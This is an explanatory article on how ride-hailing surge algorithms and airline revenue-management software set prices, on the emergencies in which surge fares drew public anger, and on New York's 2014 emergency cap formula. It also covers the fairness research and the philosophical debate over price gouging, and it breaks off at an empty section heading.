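# Emergency price caps on surge algorithms: what happens when a deployed pricing system is limited after the fact

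## How does a surge algorithm set prices, and what does it leave out?

Dynamic pricing is the practice of changing a price often, usually with software, as demand, supply or stock changes. Airlines and hotels have done it for decades. Its most controversial form is surge pricing, in which a ride-hailing app raises fares when ride requests exceed available drivers. The US company Uber introduced it in 2012. In 2024, Uber, its US rival Lyft and China's Didi together provided more than 28 billion trips and deliveries (Hall 2026, *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*).

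Surge algorithms can raise prices steeply in a disaster, and a common response is an emergency cap, a temporary limit on prices. Governments and the companies themselves have imposed such caps, mostly on software that was already running. Whether a cap added that late can work depends a good deal on what the software was doing before the cap.

### From a count of riders to a fare

The economist Juan Camilo Castillo, who had access to Uber's records and its surge algorithm, describes in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (2020) how the algorithm ran in central Houston in the spring of 2017. A grid of 1,681 hexagons, each about 400 metres across, covered the area. Every two minutes, the software counted how many people had opened the app and how many drivers were free in each hexagon and its surroundings over the previous few minutes. It used these counts to compute a multiplier to apply to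 the normal fare, which depended only on the trip's expected distance and duration. A $10 ride at 1.8x, for example, cost $18. Uber keeps the exact formula for the multiplier secret.

Most riders who opened the app (77.8%) saw a multiplier of 1, meaning no surge. Higher multipliers were usually below 2 and rarely above 3. Location and time of week together explained less than 30% of the variation, so riders and drivers had little basis for planning around surges.

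Outside researchers had inferred a similar design two years earlier. For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) ran 43 imitation copies of the app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They found that surge areas were larger and drawn by hand, that surge prices updated every five minutes, and that most surges lasted less than five minutes.

According to Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), prices now update second by second, and the rider gets a single price up front that also reflects traffic and how far a driver must travel to the pickup. Riders stopped seeing the surge multiplier in 2016, though drivers may still see one or may see a dollar amount instead. Garg and Nazerzadeh explain in *Driver Surge Pricing* (2021) that Uber moved towards the dollar amount because a multiplier pays more on long trips, so a driver could earn more during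 a surge by turning down short ones.

Platforms also steer drivers directly, with bonuses for entering particular zones. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose new bonuses every couple of minutes in *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, a paper with a Lyft co-author. They conclude that a local shortage alone doesn't justify a bonus. The extra drivers have to bring in more than the bonuses cost, and drivers are free to ignore the offer.

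### An invented market on two evenings

The market that follows is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It has one zone and one short period, and each free driver can take one request. Call the multiplier m. On a busy evening riders make 140 − 40m requests, and 40 + 20m drivers are free. At the normal fare, where m is 1, that means 100 requests for 60 drivers. Raising m shrinks the first number and enlarges the second until they meet:

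140 − 40m = 40 + 20m, so m = 100/60, or about 1.67, with about 73 rides.

Now put an emergency in the same zone. Far more people want to leave, and drivers are reluctant to come because the roads are bad or the area looks dangerous. Requests are 340 − 40m and drivers 40 + 5m:

340 − 40m = 40 + 5m, so m = 300/45, or about 6.67, again with about 73 rides.

| Invented market | Busy evening | Emergency |
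|---|---|---|
| Requests at the normal fare | 100 | 300 |
| Drivers at the normal fare | 60 | 45 |
| Multiplier at which the market clears | 1.67x | 6.67x |
| Rides | 73 | 73 |
| Drivers added by the higher price | 13 | 28 |
| Requests removed by the higher price | 27 | 227 |

The higher price attracts drivers and also determines who gets a ride. New drivers close a third of the gap between requests and cars on the busy evening, but a ninth of it in the emergency, where the rest closes because 227 people give up on getting a ride. Riders as a group pay four times as much for the same number of rides.

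The completion rate, a common measure of service, does not capture this. It is the share of ride requests that end in a completed trip, and in this market it is 100% on both evenings once the price has balanced supply and demand, because people who saw the fare and gave up never made a request.

The evidence is mixed on whether drivers' response to surge pricing is really flat. Uber's original case for surge assumed a strong response. In *New Year's Eve 2012*, Travis Kalanick (2012), then the company's chief executive, told customers that surge pricing put far more cars on the road and kept drivers out longer. Outside evidence gives this claim less support. Chen and colleagues found that surge had a small positive effect on the supply of cars and a large negative effect on demand, though they had to infer demand from cars disappearing from the map. Castillo found that drivers do move towards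 surging areas, but found no significant evidence that they worked longer shifts. He also thought it unlikely that an unexpected surge prompts many people to start work, since a high multiplier is a poor guide to what a driver will earn more than ten minutes later.

These accounts may not conflict. Drivers know when New Year's Eve is and can arrange their week around it. Uber's *Real-time and in-advance monitoring* describes planning and driver promotions for concerts and matches, with surge left to correct unexpected spikes. In a sudden emergency, which drivers can't plan for, most of the extra cars have to come from drivers already working nearby, and some of those drivers will go home. Quartz's *Uber economics* recounts that during an icy weekend in New York in December 2013, drivers stayed off the roads while Uber told customers through its app that rates had gone up to bring more cars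 out.

A high multiplier can mean that drivers are staying away or simply that demand is enormous, and the fare alone isn't enough to tell which. The economics blog Interfluidity argued that if drivers responded strongly, small price rises would be enough, so multiples of three or four suggest that they don't, but it warned against leaning on this too hard. That warning is fair. If the emergency in the invented market had the same driver response as the busy evening, 40 + 20m, the market would still clear at 5x, but with 140 rides instead of 73.

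### Airlines: fixed seats, moving price levels

An airline cannot add seats to tonight's flight by raising the fare, but it can decide how many to sell cheaply. A revenue management system is airline or hotel software that opens and closes price levels to earn the most from limited seats or rooms. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) notes that, in its classical form, the system does not set prices directly. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, obtained the data and code of a large US airline. There, a pricing department draws up a menu of fares, a revenue management department forecasts demand, and the software allocates the remaining seats among the fares. Hotels, cruise lines and car-rental firms have the same arrangement.

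In *Airline Revenue Management*, a lecture for MIT students, Belobaba works through an example of the rule. Suppose the most expensive ticket costs $1,000, the next one costs $700, and the airline expects about ten people to buy the $1,000 ticket, give or take three. Selling a seat now brings in a guaranteed $700. Holding it is worth $1,000 times the chance that a full-fare passenger buys it. For the eighth seat held back, that chance is about 75%, so holding it is worth roughly $750. For the ninth, the chance is 63% and holding is worth $630, less than the $700 from selling, so the software protects eight seats.

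His larger example has 135 seats and six fares from $140 to $670. At first, the software will sell up to 40 seats at $140. By the time 72 passengers have booked, sales at the $220 fare have run ahead of the forecast, and the recalculation closes the $140 level. This raises the price of the cheapest available seat by 57% without anyone changing the fares themselves.

At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, the software ran this recalculation daily, treated each flight separately and used no information about competitors. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* that airlines now use AI to reprice seats in real time, so the two kinds of system are less distinct than they were.

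### What the software maximises, and what it has no data on

Both are deployed optimizers, systems already in use that keep choosing actions to raise a measured quantity, here revenue or completed sales. Belobaba gives the airline's objective as total expected revenue from the flight.

The objective is less settled for ride-hailing. Kalanick said the aim was to maximise the number of cars on the road at peak times, with the price rising until there were enough of them. His description includes no price ceiling. Xu and colleagues' bonus system maximises net operating profit. Castillo found that Uber's general price level in Houston was well below the level that would have earned the most in the short run, and exactly at the level where riders gained most. His explanation is that Uber gave up some current profit to keep its customers.

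In the invented market, the software's goal barely affects the price. Software that maximised total fares would charge 1.75x on the busy evening, compared with the 1.67x that clears the market, and in the emergency both goals lead to 6.67x. So resolving whether surge serves reliability or revenue, a major subject of public debate, would clarify less about emergency prices than one might hope.

The missing data matter more. Neither kind of system measures why demand rose. Uber's *How surge pricing works* lists bad weather, rush hour and special events as causes, but the algorithm registers all of them only as more riders than drivers. It registered the hostage-taking in Sydney in December 2014 the same way. *This is how Uber's 'surge pricing' works* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that fares passed four times the normal rate while people were leaving the area. Uber made the same point in its own defence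 after the magazine publisher Consumer Reports had volunteers request similar rides within a short window to test for unfair pricing. Uber objected that its system could have registered the test as a spike in demand.

The algorithm also doesn't measure who is in danger; its prices select riders by willingness to pay. Garg and Nazerzadeh write that surge allocates rides to "the riders with the highest valuations", which is accurate if valuations are understood to depend on income and alternatives. Castillo finds that high-income riders were less sensitive to price than others. Hall reports that demand also holds up in neighbourhoods with poor public transport and few cars, because people there have no other way to travel. Accepting a 6.67x surge therefore doesn't show whether a rider is rich or stranded.

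The alternatives to surge pricing are not clearly better for riders. Under a single fixed fare, Castillo points out, scarce rides go to whoever is near a driver, and Didi, which gave up surge pricing, made its riders queue. The published version of his study, *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025), estimates that surge leaves riders better off by 3.57% of gross revenue compared with a uniform fare, with gains at every income level, while drivers lose 0.98% and Uber's current profits 0.50%. This is decent evidence for surge on ordinary days, but it comes from a few weeks on one platform in one city and provides little information about a night when the multiplier would have to reach six.

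The calculation also leaves out public anger. If Castillo is right about customer retention, people at Uber did allow for goodwill when they chose the general level of prices, but a count of open apps and free drivers doesn't measure it. Both industries rely on staff to handle what the calculation omits. Belobaba tells students that human intervention is important when demand surges for "unexplained" reasons, and Uber says its team caps surge in an area during major emergencies, which it first agreed to do in 2014.

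### Limiting the price or changing the goal

A cap needs a baseline, which is the normal price from which a cap or an increase is measured, and a trigger, which is the event or decision that puts an emergency cap into force. Many US states have laws against price gouging, which means charging far above the usual price for necessities in an emergency, and these laws also need a baseline and a trigger. A standing limit is a price rule written in advance that either always applies or takes effect under stated conditions.

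For Uber in 2017, the baseline was easy to identify because it was the fare at 1x. When there is only a single upfront price, the baseline is open to dispute. Consumer Reports used the median fare on a route as its reference price, and Uber replied that a median across different moments is not the real price of any particular trip. The baseline is also hard to set for an airline, since $140 and $670 are both normal prices for a seat on Belobaba's flight.

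A cap limits the price the software can set but doesn't change its objective. Suppose the software picks the price p that maximises revenue, R(p). With a cap at c, it maximises R(p) subject to p ≤ c. When the best price is above c, the software chooses c, but it can still raise revenue by adjusting other things it controls, such as a fee or the zones to which it draws drivers. This is one way evasion can arise, meaning conduct that defeats a cap's purpose while keeping to its wording or escaping detection, even if nobody at the company intends it. The cap also does nothing to increase the number of drivers.

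Hall describes a proposal to change what the system maximises by capping the platform's commission, the dollar difference between what the rider pays and what the driver gets, instead of the fare. A platform that can keep only, say, $3 a ride can increase its profit only by serving more rides, not by raising fares. The cap would have to be a dollar amount, because a percentage cap would again reward higher fares. It would also have to cover side fees, which the platform could otherwise add.

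Paying the platform by the ride would not have lowered the emergency fare in the invented market, though. The platform would earn the most by providing as many rides as possible, and the maximum is 73, at 6.67x. The new goal removes the reason to charge 1.75x on the busy evening but does not help the 227 people who gave up in the emergency. Helping them would require an objective that accounts for need, and the software has no data on need.

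People inside a company can also change prices by altering the algorithm's inputs. Analysts at the airline in Hortaçsu and colleagues' study thought the software was setting fares too low, so they inflated the demand forecasts they fed it, without changing its objective, and fares rose. An attorney general or a transport ministry can seldom get access to the forecasts or the objective, but they can observe the price. This is probably the main reason emergency limits are so often price caps.

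## What happened when surge pricing met storms, attacks and strikes, and were people right to object?

The emergency caps on surge pricing grew out of a few incidents, mostly in New York, Sydney and London, in which riders posted their fares online and Uber had to respond. The incidents differed a lot in how much danger people faced and how long the higher price lasted. In at least one, the riders were probably wrong about what Uber had done.

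### Two storms in New York

Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's transit system in late October 2012, and Uber's software doubled fares. Riders accused the company of price gouging on Twitter. Uber defended the increase to one of them, then backed down about 30 minutes later, HuffPost reported. For most of a day, it charged riders the normal fare while still paying drivers double.

According to Uber's account in *Hurricane Sandy / Pricing Update* (Casabian, 2012), doubling drivers' pay tripled the number of cars on the road and cost the company more than $100,000 in a single day. Uber said it could not keep that up, and it restored surge pricing for riders but waived its own fees so that the whole fare went to the driver. The post is dated Wednesday, 31 October, but HuffPost reported that surge returned on Thursday.

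That day is some of the better evidence that higher pay brings out drivers in an emergency. However, the figures are Uber's own, and some drivers would have come back anyway because the city was recovering. Castillo saw no sign of longer shifts in Houston, but drivers can plan around double pay on every trip more easily than around a brief surge.

Walk (2012), in *Uber NYC and the Sandy Surge*, accepted the economics of surge pricing but thought Uber had handled the week badly. Walk, then a product director at Google, guessed that the company had no plan for disasters and had run its normal procedures, then responded to people's distress with long posts about how marketplaces work. He proposed that local managers and head office should be able to declare an emergency, and that the app should display a notice next to the multiplier saying that all the money was going to drivers. He contrasted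 Uber with the rental site Airbnb, which had immediately waived its booking fees in the affected areas.

Uber's prices were much higher during the snowstorm of Saturday 14 December 2013. AVC's *Markets and Clearing Prices* (2013), a post on an investor's blog, put the multiplier at 3x to 5x in Manhattan for most of the night, with reports of 10x. The highest widely circulated figure is 8.25x, which appears in Outlook Business' *Short supply = high price*, a New York Times reprint. Jessica Seinfeld posted a receipt for $415. She had used Uber to get her children to a sleepover and a bar mitzvah, according to Fortune (2013). The novelist Salman Rushdie also complained, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly accused Uber of gouging.

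This time Uber did not back down. Skift (2013) printed Kalanick's reply to an outraged rider. He repeated his argument that surge brings out cars, and added that riders had agreed to the price because the app displayed it in large type and made them type in the multiplier before ordering. He told WIRED, in *Uber Boss Says Surging Prices Rescue People From the Snow*, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." He also told the New York Times that the algorithm maximises rides and would rank 1,000 trips at the normal fare above 100 trips at 11 times the fare, although the second brings in more money.

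Consent is a reasonable defence of the surge prices, since riders who paid 8.25 times the normal fare did so knowingly, and many were going to or from holiday parties. It is a weaker defence when riders had no other way home. A column in the Los Angeles Times (2013) argued that the storm showed the value of keeping regulated taxis alongside Uber, because if Uber put them out of business, nothing would check its surge prices.

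In July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap surge pricing in emergencies. During a blizzard in January 2015, Uber capped its prices and promised its share of the fares to the Red Cross. Customers complained anyway, as Primack (2015) reported with some exasperation in *Uber caps surge pricing during blizzard, but people still complain*.

### The Sydney siege

On Monday 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people hurried to leave the business district. Uber quadrupled its rates, at one point charged a minimum fare of A$100 (then about US$82), and explained in its app that "Demand is off the charts!", according to CBS News' *Uber price "surge" draws fire amid Sydney standoff*.

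At 9:35 p.m. New York time, early afternoon in Sydney, Uber tweeted that surge was on to bring more drivers out. At 10:15 p.m. it tweeted that rides out of the area would be free (Kastrenakes, *Uber briefly enabled surge pricing in Sydney during hostage situation*). Surge had started before the first tweet, so higher fares lasted longer than the 40 minutes between the two.

Uber expanded its refunds over the following days. It first offered to repay riders who wrote in, up to A$200 each according to CNN Money (2014). Eight days after the siege began, *An Apology* (Curran, 2014) stated that Uber had refunded every surge increase charged on the first day before it changed course, and had charged nobody to leave the district after that.

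Defenders of Uber objected to the headline that it had "turned on" surge for people fleeing. Reason's *No, Uber Didn't 'Turn On' Surge Pricing in Sydney* argued that the uproar was really over automation. Surge did begin automatically, but it stayed on after someone at Uber knew about the siege, since the company was tweeting about it by 9:35 p.m. In its apology, Uber said surge had started automatically and called its failure to stop it at once "the wrong decision".

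Uber already had a policy to cap prices in American emergencies, but CNN Money could not establish whether it had a similar one abroad. The Conversation noted that Uber had not applied the policy in Sydney and doubted that refunds would help the company in the long run. Uber promised to work on a global standard.

### Paris, Chelsea and a strike at JFK

Eleven months later, during the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, Uber's reputation caused it trouble over prices it had apparently not charged. Some people on social media claimed that Uber was charging panicking riders many times the usual fare, and others claimed that it had shut down altogether. Company officials denied both claims in Quartz's *In a crisis, people will believe the worst about Uber*, saying that they had switched surge off within 30 minutes of the first attack and that drivers had worked through the night and taken many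 people home for free. One American journalist deleted his accusations after other users asked for his evidence.

Uber is the only source for the 30-minute figure, and even by its account, surge pricing could have been active for part of that time. But the accusers produced no evidence that Uber gouged riders through the night. Their claims seem to have spread because they matched what had happened in Sydney.

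On the evening of Saturday 17 September 2016, a bomb in the Chelsea district of Manhattan injured 29 people. Uber fares nearly doubled, according to Roberts (2016) in *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing*. One rider reported paying $32 for a trip that usually cost $11. At 9:46 p.m., Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing around the explosion, according to Digital Trends' *Uber rescinded automated surge pricing*.

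Whether that was fast depends on when the bomb exploded. Roberts and Digital Trends put the explosion at around 9:30, so Uber would have reacted in about 15 minutes. Revesz (2016), in *Uber defends itself against criticism it raised prices in Manhattan*, put it at around 8:30, which implies a delay of about 75 minutes. Federal prosecutors later also gave the earlier time, so the longer delay is probably correct. Many complaints appeared around midnight, and neither Roberts nor Revesz could tell whether those riders were describing earlier trips or were still paying surge prices. Uber acknowledged that it might have overcharged some people by mistake and offered refunds.

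Four months later, Uber caused outrage by switching surge off. On 28 January 2017 the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, called a stoppage at JFK airport from 6 to 7 p.m. to protest against President Trump's order blocking some travellers and refugees from the Middle East. At 7:36 p.m. Uber announced that it had turned surge off at JFK. Critics accused it of breaking the strike, and #deleteuber became one of the top topics on Twitter.

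Uber said it didn't want to profit from the protest. Morris (2017), in *Uber Responds to Rage over Alleged ‘Strikebreaking’ During Immigration Protests*, thought a misunderstanding had set off the anger. The announcement came after the stoppage had ended. The train to the airport was also restricted that day, and some protesters were using Uber to get there, so high fares could have drawn the opposite accusation, that Uber was profiting from the protest or suppressing it. Morris added that earlier disputes with drivers and cities had contributed to the reaction, and some of the boycott's supporters also objected to Kalanick's seat on one of Trump's advisory panels.

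The charge that Uber broke the strike by turning off surge is also doubtful. In the invented market from the previous section, keeping the normal fare on the busy evening cuts rides from 73 to 60 because fewer drivers come. A company that wanted to carry as many of the taxis' passengers as possible would have left surge on. People could still reasonably object to the side Uber appeared to take, but a price cap can't do much about that.

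### London, Brooklyn and the grounding of November 2026

On 3 June 2017 three men attacked people on London Bridge and in Borough Market. One rider posted a fare of 2.1 times the normal rate. Uber's London manager said that the company had suspended surge pricing at about 10:50 p.m., nearly an hour after the attack began, first around the scene and soon afterwards across central London. John (2017) reported in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* that Uber also refunded riders in the affected area. Some customers disputed the timing, including one who said that the higher charges had continued past midnight. Another wrote that drivers were charging up to 10 times the normal rate. ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack* relayed both posts without confirming them.

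After most of these attacks, Uber said it had turned surge off as soon as it heard. After a bombing at Parsons Green, also in London, it told International Business Times that this usually took a few minutes once it learned what the incident was. If so, most of the delay came before anyone at Uber knew. The riders nearest the danger were the most likely to order a car during that time.

Uber had a round-the-clock security centre by 2022, but its algorithm could still raise fares in an emergency before the company intervened. On 12 April, a gunman shot ten people at a subway station in Brooklyn, and fares rose on both Uber and Lyft after the city told people to avoid the area. Both companies then turned surge off in the neighbourhood. Davalos (2022) reports in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* that Uber also capped prices across the city and promised to refund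 unintended charges, while Lyft said it was adjusting fares for certain riders. Davalos does not report the surge multiplier or when the companies turned surge off.

Refunds have sometimes followed nonviolent disruptions. Triple M reported in *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage* that when a technical fault stopped trains across Sydney, some Uber fares reached A$500 for a trip from the city centre to the outer suburb of Mount Annan, and that Uber repaid some riders.

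The largest recent test in the United States was the nationwide grounding of flights on Friday 13 November 2026. An update to the air traffic control network led to a crash that stopped departures for about five hours, according to CBS News (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026), or four, according to other outlets. As many as a million travellers had to change their plans. WSB-TV checked eight car-rental companies at Atlanta's airport just before 6 p.m. and found no cars, and it reported ride-hailing quotes "reaching into the thousands" (*With car rentals scarce, travelers affected by nationwide ground stop get creative*, 2026). *Outage math at the airport* (Kellman and Bargfeld, 2026) reports that one couple paid $400 for a four-hour Uber from Detroit to Chicago.

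These fares are weak evidence of surge pricing. None of the reports gives a multiplier or the usual price of the trip, and a four-hour ride is expensive on any day. The evidence on rental cars is a little firmer. Marketplace's *Travelers flooded car rental agencies after planes were grounded* (2026) described markups of hundreds of dollars and a family in Wichita, Kansas, who paid $680 after fees for a few hours' drive. An analyst quoted in the article pointed out that an airport has a fixed number of cars on a given day, so a higher price could do little more than decide who got one. Neither Marketplace nor the two reports on ride-hailing fares mentions a cap, a refund or an inquiry. By contrast, India's government capped airfares when they soared the previous December.

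### What people count as unfair

Economists had studied this kind of anger long before Uber existed. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians by telephone to judge short cases. In the best known, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82% called this unfair or very unfair.

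People accepted some increases. In another case, 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to charge 30 cents more for a head of lettuce after a shortage raised the wholesale price by 30 cents. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people think customers have a claim to the usual price and firms have a claim to their usual profit. By this standard, a firm may pass on a higher cost but may not use a shortage to earn more from each customer.

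By that rule, surge pricing is partly fair, like the lettuce, and partly unfair, like the shovels. Much of a higher fare goes to drivers, and getting them onto icy roads does cost more. But Uber took 20% of every fare in 2013, so its own share rose with the multiplier. It would earn $4 on a trip that normally costs $20, and $33 on the same trip at 8.25x. Waiving the fee after Sandy removed this part of the problem, as did the donation to the Red Cross in 2015. People still complained in 2015, either because they hadn't heard about the donation or because they objected to the price itself.

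A higher fare can bring out more cars, which is the main argument for surge, but the shovel question leaves this out. The shovels are already in the store, and charging $20 doesn't produce any more of them that morning. So the 82% figure is good evidence of how people react to a price rise in a shortage, but much weaker evidence of what they would think of surge if they believed it worked.

People can also call something unfair in a telephone survey without giving anything up. In an experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic, Justin Holz, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Eduardo Laguna-Müggenburg measured how much money people would give up to report a seller for gouging, and found that some were willing to pay (*Estimating the Distaste for Price Gouging with Incentivized Consumer Reports*, 2024). These people may have wanted to punish the seller or hoped to lower prices for others, and the sellers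 dealt in goods rather than rides. Still, the result suggests that the dislike is real enough to count as a harm, which Castillo's estimate that surge leaves riders better off doesn't include.

### Zwolinski and Snyder on gouging

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has argued that most people are mistaken in thinking price gouging is wrong. *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) defends sellers who raise the price of necessities in an emergency by more than their costs have risen. He argues that higher prices draw in supplies from elsewhere and discourage people from buying more than they need. In his view, laws against gouging prevent sales that both sides want and leave some buyers with nothing.

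Zwolinski's central moral argument compares the seller with people who do nothing. Most of us don't take generators to a disaster zone, and few would say that we wrong the victims by staying home. Someone who goes and sells generators at a high price to buyers who freely agree leaves those buyers better off than we do. It would be odd, he argues, if helping a little were worse than not helping at all. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. It applies where the seller had no duty to sell and the sale benefits both sides.

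In his reply, *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009), Jeremy Snyder grants that higher prices can increase supply but objects that they restrict access. When the price of an essential good climbs steeply, poor people cannot afford it, though they need it as much as anyone. Snyder argues that a seller who lets this happen fails to treat them with equal respect. His argument applies only to necessities, not luxuries.

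Zwolinski replied the same year, in *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, that anyone who objects to how price gouging distributes goods has to name an arrangement that would distribute them better. Selling at the old price until the shelves are empty favours whoever arrives first, often someone with a car and free time. He also made clear that he was arguing only that gouging is permissible, not that gougers are admirable.

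Zwolinski and Snyder agree on more of the economics than their papers' titles suggest, but they compare a sale during a disaster with different alternatives. Zwolinski compares it with no sale, because the seller could have stayed away. Snyder compares it with a sale on fairer terms, because a person who chooses to sell necessities in a disaster takes on some responsibility for who can get them. If Zwolinski's comparison is right, almost any price that a buyer accepts is permissible. Snyder's comparison gives the buyer's consent little weight, since the people with the strongest complaint never bought anything.

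Uber's decision after Sandy helps separate the two issues, because the company paid drivers one price and charged riders another. Suppose it had done the same in the invented emergency, with drivers earning 6.67x and riders paying the normal fare. The number of rides would have stayed the same, so just as many people would have gone without. Uber's bill for the evening would have been more than 400 normal fares. The need to attract drivers therefore justifies paying them more, but doesn't by itself show that riders should bear the cost. The rider's price only determines who gets the rides, and Snyder's principle favours neither the highest bidders nor the people nearest a car.

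The non-worseness claim also fits drivers better than it fits Uber. A driver has no duty to go out in a blizzard or towards a bombing, and deserves extra pay for doing it. Uber was already operating in these cities and had told people to count on it. Kalanick wrote in his reply to the angry rider, "Uber is reliable, always." Someone who left the car at home because of that promise is worse off than if Uber had never existed. So are riders in a city that has lost its taxis, a worry raised in the Los Angeles Times.

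Riders therefore had good reason to object to surge prices in Sydney, and to those charged in Chelsea and London before the company turned surge off. Getting away from an attack is a necessity, and the company could afford to cover a few hours of higher pay for drivers, as it had for most of a day after Sandy. The case against the 2013 snowstorm prices is weaker. Many of those trips were optional, the price was clear, and paying drivers several times the normal fare all night across a city would have cost far more. Riders who had no other safe way home had a stronger case.

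## How did Uber's emergency cap work, and who switched it on?

Uber's emergency cap came from a legal dispute in New York. In April 2014 the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote in the New York Times that Uber had charged up to eight times its base price in bad weather over the previous year. According to the extract in Planetizen's *A Shot Across the Bow of the Shared Economy* (2014), his office was investigating whether this broke the law he had used to sue petrol stations after Hurricane Sandy. That July, Uber signed an agreement with him to cap surge pricing in emergencies and adopted the same policy in its other American markets.

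### The law and the agreement

New York passed its price-gouging law in the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were rising. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Price gouging*, forbids charging an "unconscionably excessive price" for vital and necessary goods or services during an "abnormal disruption of the market". It covers offers as well as sales, so a seller can break the law by quoting such a price, even if the customer turns it down.

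Under the law, a court decides whether a price is unconscionably excessive, with no set percentage or dollar limit. The attorney general can make an initial case by showing a gross disparity with what the same seller charged immediately before the disruption, or by showing that similar goods or services were easy to get nearby for far less. The seller can answer that its profit margin stayed the same, or that costs outside its control went up. These defences are close to the standard of fairness Kahneman and his colleagues found in their telephone survey.

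Such tests are easier to apply to a shop with price tags than to Uber. Uber's multiplier might be 1x at 6:00 and 2.5x at 6:30, so the price "immediately before" a storm depended on the minute. Its costs were also hard to separate from its prices, since drivers' pay rose with the fare. A fixed formula let both sides avoid arguing about these points, and no court had to decide whether a ride home counts as a vital and necessary service.

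The agreement covered Uber's uberX, Uber Black and Uber SUV services throughout New York State, according to the Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber*. Vaughan reported in *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* that it took effect immediately and ran for three years.

The agreement used the same trigger as the law, an abnormal disruption. The disruption can be actual or "imminently threatened", and it can come from severe weather, a power failure, a strike, civil disorder, war, a national or local emergency, or any other cause that leads the governor to declare a state of emergency. The wording leaves unclear whether the governor's declaration is required for every cause or only for the last. City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* treats it as required for every cause. The summary in the New York State Attorney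 General's *Attorney General James Announces Price Gouging Rules to Protect Consumers* (2023) attaches it only to the last. If City AM's reading is right, a blizzard or a strike doesn't trigger the law until the governor declares a state of emergency.

### A ceiling taken from Uber's own prices

To find the ceiling, Uber looked back over the preceding 60 days, set aside the three highest prices, and took the highest price that was left. City AM adds that the three prices had to come from different days. In symbols, if M₁ is the highest multiplier on the most expensive day, M₂ the highest on the next most expensive day, and so on, then

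cap = M₄.

Suppose the four highest daily multipliers were 4.0, 3.8, 3.6 and 3.5. The cap would be 3.5x, so a ride that normally costs $20 could cost at most $70.

The rule about different days matters because the algorithm recalculated its prices every few minutes. A single unusually busy Saturday could produce dozens of readings near 4.0, and discarding three of them would barely lower the cap. Discarding the three most expensive days instead removes New Year's Eve and a couple of other exceptional nights.

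City AM also began its story by saying that Uber would no longer apply surge pricing in emergencies. This was wrong, because Uber still applied surge pricing up to a cap. The misunderstanding may help explain why some riders later felt cheated.

The ceiling came entirely from prices that Uber's own software had already charged. This is defensible because the law compares a seller's emergency price with its usual one, and a company can hardly claim that it can't operate at a price it charged last month. The formula also adjusts to each city, so nobody has to decide what multiplier is fair in Boston. But a price people accepted on a busy Saturday night may not be acceptable in a disaster, when they may have no choice about travelling. Snyder's objection to gouging, that it shuts poor people out of necessities, applies to a 3.5x fare in a disaster even if Uber charged the same fare three weeks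 earlier.

The formula also raises Uber's emergency cap when its ordinary peaks rise. Four expensive evenings would be enough. If the highest peaks in the previous two months were 6.0, 5.5, 5.2 and 5.0, the cap would be 5x and the $20 ride could cost $100. This can happen by accident. Uber would gain little by doing it on purpose, since it would have to overcharge its regular customers before a storm that might never come. Uber's *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters*, which announced the national policy, refers to the three highest-priced "non-emergency days", so declared emergencies apparently didn't count towards the next cap. A severe storm that nobody declared an emergency would count as an ordinary day.

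The season also affects the cap. For the blizzard of 26 January 2015, the 60 days went back to Thanksgiving and included the Christmas parties and New Year's Eve. If the same storm had come in March, the preceding two months would have been quieter and the cap perhaps lower.

*Uber caps price hike during blizzard* (Geier, 2015) gives Uber's price ceilings for the 2015 blizzard, and *You Can Still Get Uber and Lyft During the Blizzard* (Chew, 2016) gives those for the next big one.

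| Storm | Service | Ceiling | Most that a normally $20 ride could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Uber, New York | 2.8x | $56 |
| January 2015 | Uber, Boston | 2.9x | $58 |
| January 2015 | Lyft, all cities | 2x | $40 |
| January 2016 | uberX, New York | 3.5x | $70 |
| January 2016 | Uber Black, New York | 2.8x | $56 |
| January 2016 | Lyft, where officials had declared an emergency | Surge off | $20 |

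New York's cap seems to have risen by a quarter between 2015 and 2016, but the figures are only roughly comparable. Geier gives one figure for the whole city in 2015, while the 2016 figures are separate for each service, and Uber Black's is still 2.8x.

Lyft's cap was simpler than Uber's. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*, Lyft never charged more than three times its regular rate, even on ordinary days, so in the 2015 storm it only had to lower its existing limit to 2x. A flat 2x cap ignores price differences between cities but is easy to remember, whereas Uber's cap had to be calculated from 60 days of prices that only Uber had.

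A ceiling of around 3x hardly restrained the algorithm on ordinary days. Multipliers in Houston in 2017 were rarely above 3x, and the busy evening in the invented market clears at 1.67x. The cap would limit the invented emergency, which clears at 6.67x, and it would have ruled out the 8.25x of the 2013 snowstorm and the quadrupled fares in Sydney. It would still have allowed the doubled fares after Sandy and the 2.1x that a rider posted during the London attack. After attacks, Uber usually turned surge off completely, which went further than its agreement with New York required.

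Compliance became harder to check while the agreement was still in force. A rider who saw 3.1x in the app in January 2015 could tell that Uber had broken its promise of 2.8x. After Uber removed the multiplier from riders' screens in 2016, riders could check the cap only if they knew what the trip would normally have cost at that hour.

### The gift to the Red Cross

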